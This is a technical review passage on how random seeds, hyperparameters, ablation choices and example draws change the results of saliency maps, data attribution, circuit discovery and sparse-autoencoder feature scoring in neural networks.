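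Bansal and colleagues warn that accuracy averaged over a whole dataset, which is what researchers usually report, does not reveal this sensitivity. The effects of a new seed should mostly cancel across 1,735 images, like the run-to-run changes in the biology test, while a setting that shifts the scores of most images in the same direction is easier to detect. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME produced 130 times as much variation in the average insertion score as changing the seed, and changing the number of steps in Meaningful Perturbation produced 74 times as much. A doctor who needs an explanation of one scan therefore can't rely on a stable average, because the seed may still change that explanation.

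### Randomised networks as a sanity check

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), proposed a test for heatmaps that doesn't require a correct answer to compare them against. Researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recompute the heatmap after each step. If the heatmap explains what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights disappear. An edge detector's output can look like a convincing explanation, but it would fail this test because it depends only on the image.

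The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed with random weights. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, also failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found the same pattern, as all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

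For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result of Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomization test depended on whether they compared absolute or signed scores. The heatmaps of absolute scores stayed similar as the weights became random, but with signed scores the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the network does, and bright pixels tend to get large scores of either sign. Taking absolute values keeps the pattern that comes from the image and discards the signs, which depend on the network.

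In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that Guided Backprop failed sanity checks partly because of the tasks used. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so saliency maps for a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They built tasks where the relevant region was known. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

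Their evidence is example heatmaps, not similarities measured over a test set, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop always ignores the network. It does not make the method safe for debugging, because on ordinary photographs its heatmaps stayed the same when the weights were made random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reasonably concludes that a verdict applies to a combination of method, network and task.

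In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the order of randomisation. Starting at the top leaves the lower layers intact, so a pixel that those layers ignore should get a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the intact layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and random weights happen to give that group a positive total. By their theorem, the other group then has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around a randomised layer, so the outputs stay correlated with the originals. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same.

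Binder and colleagues also object to the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common similarity measure that depends on the covariance between matching patches of two heatmaps. Freshly drawn random noise has zero covariance on average, so its SSIM is close to zero, the best possible result in this test. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they score well. When Binder and colleagues instead replaced the highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured the drop in the prediction, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

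The dispute is now mainly about how much the test can prove. Its critics agree that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, provided that researchers keep the signs of attributions where they are meaningful and try more than one task. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original top-down procedure, and its heatmaps from before and after randomisation are more similar by Pearson's correlation than by rank correlation.

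### Fill-in values in deletion tests

Tests that remove pixels have their own setting, the value that replaces each removed pixel. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes a typical version, in which researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels in steps of 5%, up to 45% of the image, replace them with the average colour and track the network's accuracy. A faster fall suggests a better attribution method. But accuracy may also fall because the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. Some researchers therefore train a new network on the altered images.

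Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the holes left by removed pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and a retrained network can infer the answer from the hole. Accuracy stays high, which makes the good method look bad. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only the positions of the removed pixels reached almost 80% accuracy for one method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

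To hide the holes, Rong and colleagues estimated each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and added a little noise. The table shows how four versions of integrated gradients ranked after retraining. SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad² and VarGrad each combine the attributions from noisy copies of an image in a different way.

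| Rank | Fixed colour, most important pixels first | Fixed colour, least important pixels first | Neighbour estimate, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |
| 2 | VarGrad | Plain | Plain |
| 3 | SmoothGrad² | SmoothGrad² | SmoothGrad² |
| 4 | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | VarGrad |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, SmoothGrad ranked either worst or best, depending on which pixels were removed first. Across the eight methods in the study, the rank correlation between the two removal orders was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the neighbour estimate. The neighbour estimate also made retraining largely unnecessary. It raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

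Agreement between removal orders does not prove that a ranking is correct. The network given only the masks of removed pixels is stronger evidence against filling them with a fixed colour, because it demonstrates the fault directly. A correlation of 0.61 also leaves considerable disagreement between the orders. Some of it may be legitimate, because removing important pixels first tests whether a method can find them, while removing unimportant pixels first tests whether it can identify irrelevant ones.

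No fill-in value has become standard. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across several settings instead of choosing one. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and concluded that the field still lacks a standard protocol and a consensus on metrics. For now, a claim that one attribution method beats another applies only to the fill-in values and removal orders tested.

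### Influence of training examples

Attribution to training examples has an advantage over heatmaps, because researchers can retrain the model without some examples and see what happens. *Influence functions* estimate the effect of such a change without retraining. Apart from its sign, the influence of training example *i* on a test output is

*g*ᵀ(*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

Here *g* is the gradient of the test output, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, *H* is the Hessian of the training loss, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a regularization strength, not the learning coefficient. In a direction with curvature μ, the formula multiplies the components of the two gradients and divides the product by μ + λ. Without λ, very flat directions would dominate the result.

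The choice of λ can change which of two training examples has more influence on a test output. Suppose example A affects the output only through a direction of curvature 1, where the product of the gradients is 1, and example B only through a direction of curvature 0.001, where the product is 0.01. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduces B's influence from 9.1 to 0.91 but A's only from 1.0 to 0.99, so A becomes the more influential example.

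Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, swept the settings of several data attribution methods on a handwritten-digit classifier, a small image classifier and the language model GPT-2. They retrained each model 50 times on random subsets of its training data. For each subset, they added up the influences of its examples. They then computed the rank correlation between these totals and the retrained models' outputs, which is called the *linear datamodeling score*.

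Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score for a version of influence functions that approximates the inverse matrix with the conjugate gradients algorithm. Someone comparing methods at the lower value could easily dismiss one that works well at the higher value. Good settings also did not transfer between datasets. Computing influences from the model after five passes through the training data gave the best result on handwritten digits but a poor one on the image classifier. In some cases the score fell as training continued, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

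### Choosing regularization without retraining

The score shows which value of λ works best, but computing it usually takes hundreds or thousands of retrained models. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that they could compute from the trained model alone. They replaced *H* with the empirical Fisher information matrix *F*, an approximation built from the training gradients, and defined

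*t*ₖ = *g*ᵀ(*F* + λ*I*)⁻ᵏ*Fg* and ξ = *t*₂/√(*t*₁*t*₃).

The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when a few flat directions dominate the influences, and it approaches 1 when λ is much larger than the curvatures. The procedure computes ξ for each candidate λ, averages it over some test examples and chooses the λ whose average is closest to 0.5. In the example with A and B, suppose the test gradient is 1 in the steep direction and 0.1 in the flat one. Then ξ is 0.11 at λ = 0.0001, 0.37 at 0.01 and 0.99 at 0.1, so the procedure would choose a λ of about 0.014.

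The theory behind this rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues proved that raising λ improves a closely related score whenever another quantity exceeds ξ, but computing that quantity requires retraining. They replaced it with 0.5 because that worked well, and report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well. In six experiments, the chosen λ generally gave a much better score than no regularization, and in many cases came close to the best score. The rule also worked for TRAK, a related method outside the original derivation. But it covers only the regularization strength, and all the evidence for it uses the same score.

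### Equally accurate models

These sweeps usually change the attribution method and keep the trained model fixed. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) instead kept the method fixed and varied the model. It trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 regularization strengths and 100 splits of the patients into training and test groups.

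The strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they relied on different genes. LIME ranked the gene HMGCS2 among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly regularised models and in none for the weakly regularised models. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

To find out how much of this variation came from the models, Bensmail also used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. SHAP always gives the same explanation of the same logistic regression model, and training has a single best solution for given data and regularization, so differences between SHAP explanations within one division of the patients must come from the models. LIME's random sampling adds further variation. Two strongly regularized models shared 93% of their top 50 genes under SHAP and 78% under LIME.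 For two weakly regularized models, the figures were 95% and 62%. LIME's sampling probably accounts for much of the gap, although the two methods also explain slightly different outputs. With other kinds of model, researchers can separate the two sources of variation by running the attribution method several times on one model and then on several retrained models.

Whether the regularisation strength counts as an estimator setting depends on the estimand. If a biologist wants to know which genes distinguish tumours, the whole training process is the estimator and the strength is one of its settings. But a hospital asking why its classifier flagged a sample has a fixed model, so the strength is part of what it wants explained. Accuracy is only a slight guide to choosing the strength. The strongly regularised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 data splits, but by very little, and the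 default strength in a popular software library is relatively weak.

Biologists often average explanations over a grid of regularization strengths, but the result depends on the grid. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each used one grid centred on strong regularization and one centred on weak. For each grid, the researcher set aside the 25 genes that all the models shared and chose ten others for further study. On average, only 2.4 of the ten genes matched between the grids, although the average accuracies differed by 0.06 percentage points.

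### Settings that interact

With five settings and four values of each, sweeping one setting at a time takes 16 runs, while trying every combination takes 1,024. But a sweep measures a setting's effect only at the reference values of the others, and the effect can reverse when those values change.

Sweeping one setting at a time can mislead when settings interact, as they do in TRAK, which saves computation by projecting gradients onto fewer random dimensions. More dimensions preserve more information, yet TRAK's developers had found that adding them could lower the score. Wang and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and the regularization strength λ together, and found that large projections did badly only when λ was too low. With λ tuned, more dimensions improved the score. TRAK's default is λ = 0, so sweeping only the number of dimensions at that default would suggest that larger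 projections are harmful. Wang and colleagues varied at most two settings at once, so their experiments could not detect an interaction that appears only when three change together.

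## Repeated runs of circuit discovery

Circuit discovery has more settings than most attribution methods, and it ends by applying a cut-off to scores to select which parts of the model are in the circuit. Researchers test how much the result depends on these choices by rerunning the whole procedure with new data or different settings and comparing the circuits.

### From two sentences to a circuit

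Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard task for studying circuits. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers pair this *clean* input with a *corrupted* one that has a different correct answer, such as the same sentence ending in "Mary bought flowers for".

Activation patching then takes three runs. The first processes the clean input and stores the activations, and the second processes the corrupted input. The third repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean value. Suppose the logit of "Mary" (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the logit of "John" is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run. The patch has restored 1.5 of the 6 points lost between the clean and corrupted runs, so the component's effect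 score is 0.25.

A component can be an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or an *edge*, which carries one component's output to one later component. Researchers score every component on many sentence pairs, average each component's scores and keep the components above a threshold as the circuit. The settings include the corrupted input, the type of component, the output metric, the averaging rule and the threshold.

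The corrupted input determines which components the search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the ones that represent the language. The search misses any component that responds the same way to the original and corrupted inputs.

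The results also depend on the direction of patching. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover the behaviour, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. This kind of redundancy occurs in transformers, where backup heads sometimes take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

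Exact patching requires a separate run for each component on each sentence pair. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges together, using two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the two inputs by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes linearly with the activation. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the inputs, as integrated gradients does.

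### Noise, token replacement and metrics

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting an input. One adds Gaussian noise to the model's representation of the key words. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

An influential earlier study used noise to argue that language models recall facts in their early-middle MLP blocks. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the analysis on GPT-2 XL, they found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely visible one with token replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

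Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. In GPT-2 small, a few "name mover" heads copy the answer in the IOI task, and on clean sentences they give the correct name 58% of their attention on average. After token replacement, they attend to the other name, as the new sentence requires. After noise, they give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

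The choice of output metric can hide components that harm performance. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name. After token replacement, the correct name has an average probability of 0.03, so patching in a harmful head cannot lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a drop of 0.027. This head's drop was 0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability but found it when they measured the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

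The metric also changed which words in a factual prompt seemed to matter. The table gives the total effect of patching at the subject's last token divided by the total effect of patching at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token matters more under probability and less under logit difference, so the metric alone reverses the order.

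Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise wherever suitable words exist, measuring logit difference rather than probability, and corrupting different words in turn. They detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John" in IOI sentences, but almost every technique detected all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". Avoiding noise removes a likely source of error, but no best practice can determine which word to corrupt, because each choice traces different information.

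### The ablation as part of the task

To test a circuit, researchers usually *ablate* (replace) the activations outside it and measure its *faithfulness*, which is how closely the remaining model reproduces the original output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in such a test, including the replacement value and whether to ablate nodes (whole components) or edges. It compares seven published studies and finds that no two made the same six choices.

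"Interpretability in the Wild" reported that its circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. It measured this by replacing each node outside the circuit with its average activation at each word position. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave higher scores, while using activations from another sentence instead of averages tended to give lower ones. Ignoring word positions also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave negative scores because the circuit preferred the wrong name.

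Edge-level tests can also be stricter than component-level tests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits in five Pythia models on a copying task. Keeping every outgoing connection from each selected component, rather than only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Faithfulness scores also depend on whether logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the order also changed the score of the IOI circuit, where a few single sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of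 LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes most such extremes to division by a number close to zero, not to a missing part of the circuit.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. It therefore belongs to the circuit if researchers replace its activation with zero, but not if they replace it with the activation from another input (resampling). An earlier benchmark had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for algorithms that searched by resampling, and the algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues matched the two ablations, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

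The same disagreement occurs in trained models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations barely varied between questions. The neurons matter for answering in this format, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

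### A hundred bootstrap samples

Even with every setting fixed, the circuit researchers find depends on which inputs they use. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this dependence in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B's instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model must name a year later than a given one.

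They first computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on one pair of inputs at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across pairs was often about half its mean. Each effect is exact for its pair, so this variation comes from differences between inputs, not from measurement error. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the gradient approximation added further variation.

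Next, they drew 100 *bootstrap* samples for each model and task. A bootstrap sample is drawn from the original dataset with replacement and has the same number of inputs, so some inputs appear several times and about 37% do not appear. They ran EAP-IG on each sample and compared every pair of circuits. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

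That average covers eight combinations of model and task, with means from 0.33 to 1.00. The mean of 1.00 came from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the same method with standard settings returns a circuit of one edge. Without this case, the average falls to 0.50. Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small on the tasks that allow a comparison.

Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than bootstrapping did. Méloux and colleagues reworded prompts for five of the eight combinations, and the mean Jaccard index was 0.80, compared with 0.43 for bootstrap samples of the same five. They suggest that the general mechanism may be more stable than the edges found with any one sample.

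### Equal errors and different edges

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. The table shows six variants for the instruction-tuned Llama model on Greater-Than. *Error* is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The *median circuit*, which they use as the reference for comparison, is the same as the circuit in the first row. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

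| Scoring method | Aggregation | Replacement | Error | Edges | Edges shared with median circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 0.19 | 28 | 28 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 0.20 | 16 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Gradient at both inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 0.20 | 16 | 13 | 0.419 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 0.20 | 23 | 15 | 0.417 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted | 0.20 | 17 | 4 | 0.098 |
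| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted | 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 0.086 |

The last circuit differs from the first in both aggregation and replacement value, so the index of 0.086 does not isolate the effect of either setting. In the second row, changing only the replacement value gave a circuit that lies entirely inside the median circuit. The last circuit shares three edges with the median circuit, so it can share at most three with the second-row circuit. Changing only the aggregation from sum to median therefore replaced most of the edges.

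The nearly equal errors are weak evidence that these circuits explain the model equally well. The five variants with corrupted replacements also had the same average difference from the full model's output probabilities, to two significant digits. With so few edges in place, the output may depend mainly on the replaced activations, whichever edges the method selects. Comparing the circuits with an empty one would test this. On IOI, the same five variants gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that all disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so they are poor explanations however stable they are.

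### How a threshold magnifies small changes

Averaging makes edge scores much steadier than the variation between inputs suggests. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the average over 1,000 independent inputs has a standard error of only 3% of that mean. But many edges have nearly equal scores. If two edges have true scores 2% apart and independent errors of this size, the weaker edge will score higher in about a third of samples. With exact effects that vary half as much, the weaker edge would still score higher in about a fifth of samples.

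When a threshold determines which edges are kept, these small changes can add or remove an edge. Suppose ten edges have high scores, another 100 are nearly tied, and the researcher keeps the top 50. Every circuit will contain the same ten strong edges and a nearly random 40 of the rest. Two such circuits share 26 edges on average out of 74 distinct ones, so their Jaccard index is about 0.35 even though the strong edges never change. Removing disconnected edges can increase the difference, because losing one edge can disconnect the rest of its chain, which is then removed too.

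*Certified Circuits* (2026) reduces this effect by leaving out components whose inclusion is uncertain, instead of always selecting a fixed number. Across 40 random seeds for each of 100 image classes, the mean Jaccard index was 0.973. Components near the cut-off therefore seem to cause much of the instability between seeds. The dataset stayed the same, however, so the test does not show how similar the circuits would be with new data.

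### Explanations for the instability

Méloux and colleagues stress that their data cannot separate the possible causes of the instability. It is consistent with *non-identifiability*, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit, but it could also come from small samples or approximation error, both of which researchers could reduce. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes form separate clusters. The method may be switching between several valid circuits, but a few edges near the threshold could produce the same pattern.

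Wu and colleagues tested the role of approximation error. They noticed that EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the two inputs, even when the activation hardly moves. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves. Suppose an input *x* rises from 0 to 1. One branch of the network computes *y* = *x*² and adds *y*² to the output, while another adds 0.8*x*.

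| Method | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 0.8 |
| EAP, gradient at *x* = 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| EAP-IG | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| CEAP | 1 | 0.8 |

EAP-IG puts the branches in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always orders branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. They also compared circuits from samples of 1,000 inputs in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, so better approximation can reduce the instability.

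Wu and colleagues also found variation that is not noise. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues' finding that circuits are stable under rewording. But Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which may hide such groups. A circuit averaged over several templates may describe a mixture of mechanisms that the model never uses together.

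The case for non-identifiability is strongest in small networks, where researchers can check every possible circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier study led by Méloux, found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error. Yavuz applied exhaustive search to pretrained models by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. In 28 cases, patching all 12 neurons with activations from the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect on their own.

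Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar redundancy in larger circuits. They ran a discovery algorithm three times on inputs of the same kind, and the mean Jaccard index between runs ranged from 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.39 in the largest. They also extracted circuits from common and rare words. Edges found only in the circuits for one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges almost as much as on their own. The researchers concluded that the different circuits implement the same computation. The same tests did detect a real difference in small models trained to use two separate rules.

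*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for IOI in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. The sentences on which the circuits succeeded also overlapped barely more than chance would predict (0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the two most common descriptions of the circuits, one attributed the behaviour to early layers and the other attributed the same behaviour to late layers.

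Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the ablation and the metric fixed, while Mahale varied both, so many of Mahale's circuits are answers to different questions. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy was as low as 51% among the smallest, so these could hardly be interchangeable versions of a working mechanism. Agreement was also low among the large, accurate circuits, but this shows only that they made their few mistakes on different sentences. Mahale's result is strong evidence that defensible settings lead to conflicting descriptions, but much weaker evidence about how many mechanisms the model has.

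### A possible stable core

The Jaccard index weights all edges equally, so it can be low even if the most important edges never change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable "functional core". They collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying several settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, far fewer than random selection would produce. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to their table of frequencies, but they report seven in the text.

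In the Pythia models, the edges common to all five input conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding edges shared by most conditions raised this to at least 99% in every model except the smallest. *CIRCUS* (2026) found 625 edges that appeared in all 25 configurations in its grid, and their average influence score was about 70 times that of edges found in only one. But when the study removed edges to test their effects, the rank correlation between stability and effect was only 0.29, so a stable edge is not necessarily important.

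A stable core may also have little to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but overlapped heavily with circuits for other tasks because they shared most of their MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples. Three of the four most frequent edges in the Greater-Than circuits connect MLP blocks to each other or to the output, so GPT-2 small may use them for many tasks. Running the same search on unrelated tasks would show which edges are specific to comparing years.

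## Variance decomposition of scores for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) often has tens of thousands of features. That is too many for people to examine by hand, so researchers use language models to describe the features and score the descriptions. They compare kinds of SAE by their average scores, and use the scores of individual features to decide which ones to study.

### How a feature gets its score

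One language model, the explainer, reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "diseases, infections, and medical conditions". Another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active. *Simulation* is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Detection* measures how well the scorer separates texts that activate the feature from random ones. In *fuzzing*, software highlights some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. *Purity* measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept. Guessing gives about 0 for simulation and 0.5 for detection and fuzzing.

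### Dividing the variance between choices

A variance decomposition estimates how much each choice in a procedure contributes to the spread of the results. Suppose scores average 0.60 on one collection of texts and 0.80 on another, but 0.69 for one SAE architecture and 0.71 for another. The choice of texts moves a score 0.10 from the midpoint of 0.70, and the choice of architecture moves it 0.01. Squaring these distances gives variances of 0.01 and 0.0001, so the choice of texts accounts for 99% of the sum.

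In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) decomposed the variance of feature scores for SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus (the Pile or C4, both general collections; Wikipedia; or computer code), the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. Each draw took ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most. They also compared three SAE architectures. The table shows each choice's share of the variance for Pythia-160M.

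| Choice | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| Draw of examples | 50% | 20% | 11% | 63% |
| Explainer | 5% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Wording | 4% | 8% | 29% | 7% |
| Architecture | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The four pipeline choices together explained more of the variance than architecture did for every score in both models. In the study's main text, the draw alone accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and architecture for under 7%. The table's figures differ slightly but support the same conclusion. Architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 46%.

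Including code probably raised the corpus's share of the variance, since the mean simulation score on Pythia-160M was 0.57 for code and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the other three corpora. The shares add up to about 100% without counting differences between features, so they describe only how the remaining variation divides among the five choices.

The statistical model behind the table omits interactions, which are the only effects that can reverse a comparison made under identical settings. We therefore cannot use the decomposition to estimate how often a new draw would reverse such a comparison. The decomposition is much stronger evidence against comparing scores from papers that used different pipelines, the practice van der Ben and colleagues mainly warn about.

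### Noise from the draw of examples

The intraclass correlation (ICC) across draws was close to zero for simulation (−0.02 on Pythia-160M and −0.05 on Apertus-8B) and for purity (−0.01 and −0.08). A feature's simulation or purity score on one draw was therefore almost useless for predicting the same score on another. One Pythia feature responds to algebraic equations, and the explainer described it in nearly the same words after all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, a variation that comparing the descriptions would not have revealed.

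Part of the draw's effect seems to be common to all features. The mean simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus-8B. Purity showed the same pattern. Independent samples for each feature would be unlikely to produce it, but a random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 texts might. Such shifts cancel when scores from the same draw are compared. By the published figures, removing them would raise the ICC on Pythia-160M to about 0.12 for both scores, which is still very low. Researchers would have to average about 22 draws to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

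Short tests probably explain much of the remaining noise. Detection used ten activating and ten random texts per feature, so one changed verdict moves the score by 0.05. Within a draw, the standard deviation between features on Pythia-160M was also about 0.05, so the features are very hard to tell apart. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 texts of each kind, which would cut this sampling error by about two-thirds. To the extent that the noise comes from short tests, the draw is a numerical setting, and using more texts would reduce its effect.

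The scores were more repeatable when the texts stayed the same. After rewording, the ICC was between 0.82 and 0.93 for simulation and detection. Fuzzing was the exception, at 0.24 and 0.27, so a paraphrase could change a feature's fuzzing score considerably.

### Stable means and unstable top tens

On Apertus-8B, the mean detection score stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws, but the lists of the ten highest-scoring features from different draws overlapped no more than random lists would. Their Jaccard index was 0.99 times the value expected by chance. Two random lists of ten from about 160 features share 0.6 features on average. Because detection scores move in steps of 0.05, many features must also tie near the top, and the order of tied features is arbitrary.

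Top-ten lists for simulation also overlapped at about the chance rate, both between draws and between corpora. The differences between corpora are harder to interpret because they may be real. One feature responds to infections in ordinary text and, according to the explainer, to computer viruses in code. Another might respond only to a pattern found in prose, so a low score on code would be correct. In such cases the corpus is a definitional setting, because "interpretable on Wikipedia" and "interpretable on code" are different properties.

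Van der Ben and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since the lists disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. However, changing the corpus also changes the set of examples, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of specialised features from sampling noise. Drawing several samples from each corpus could separate the two.

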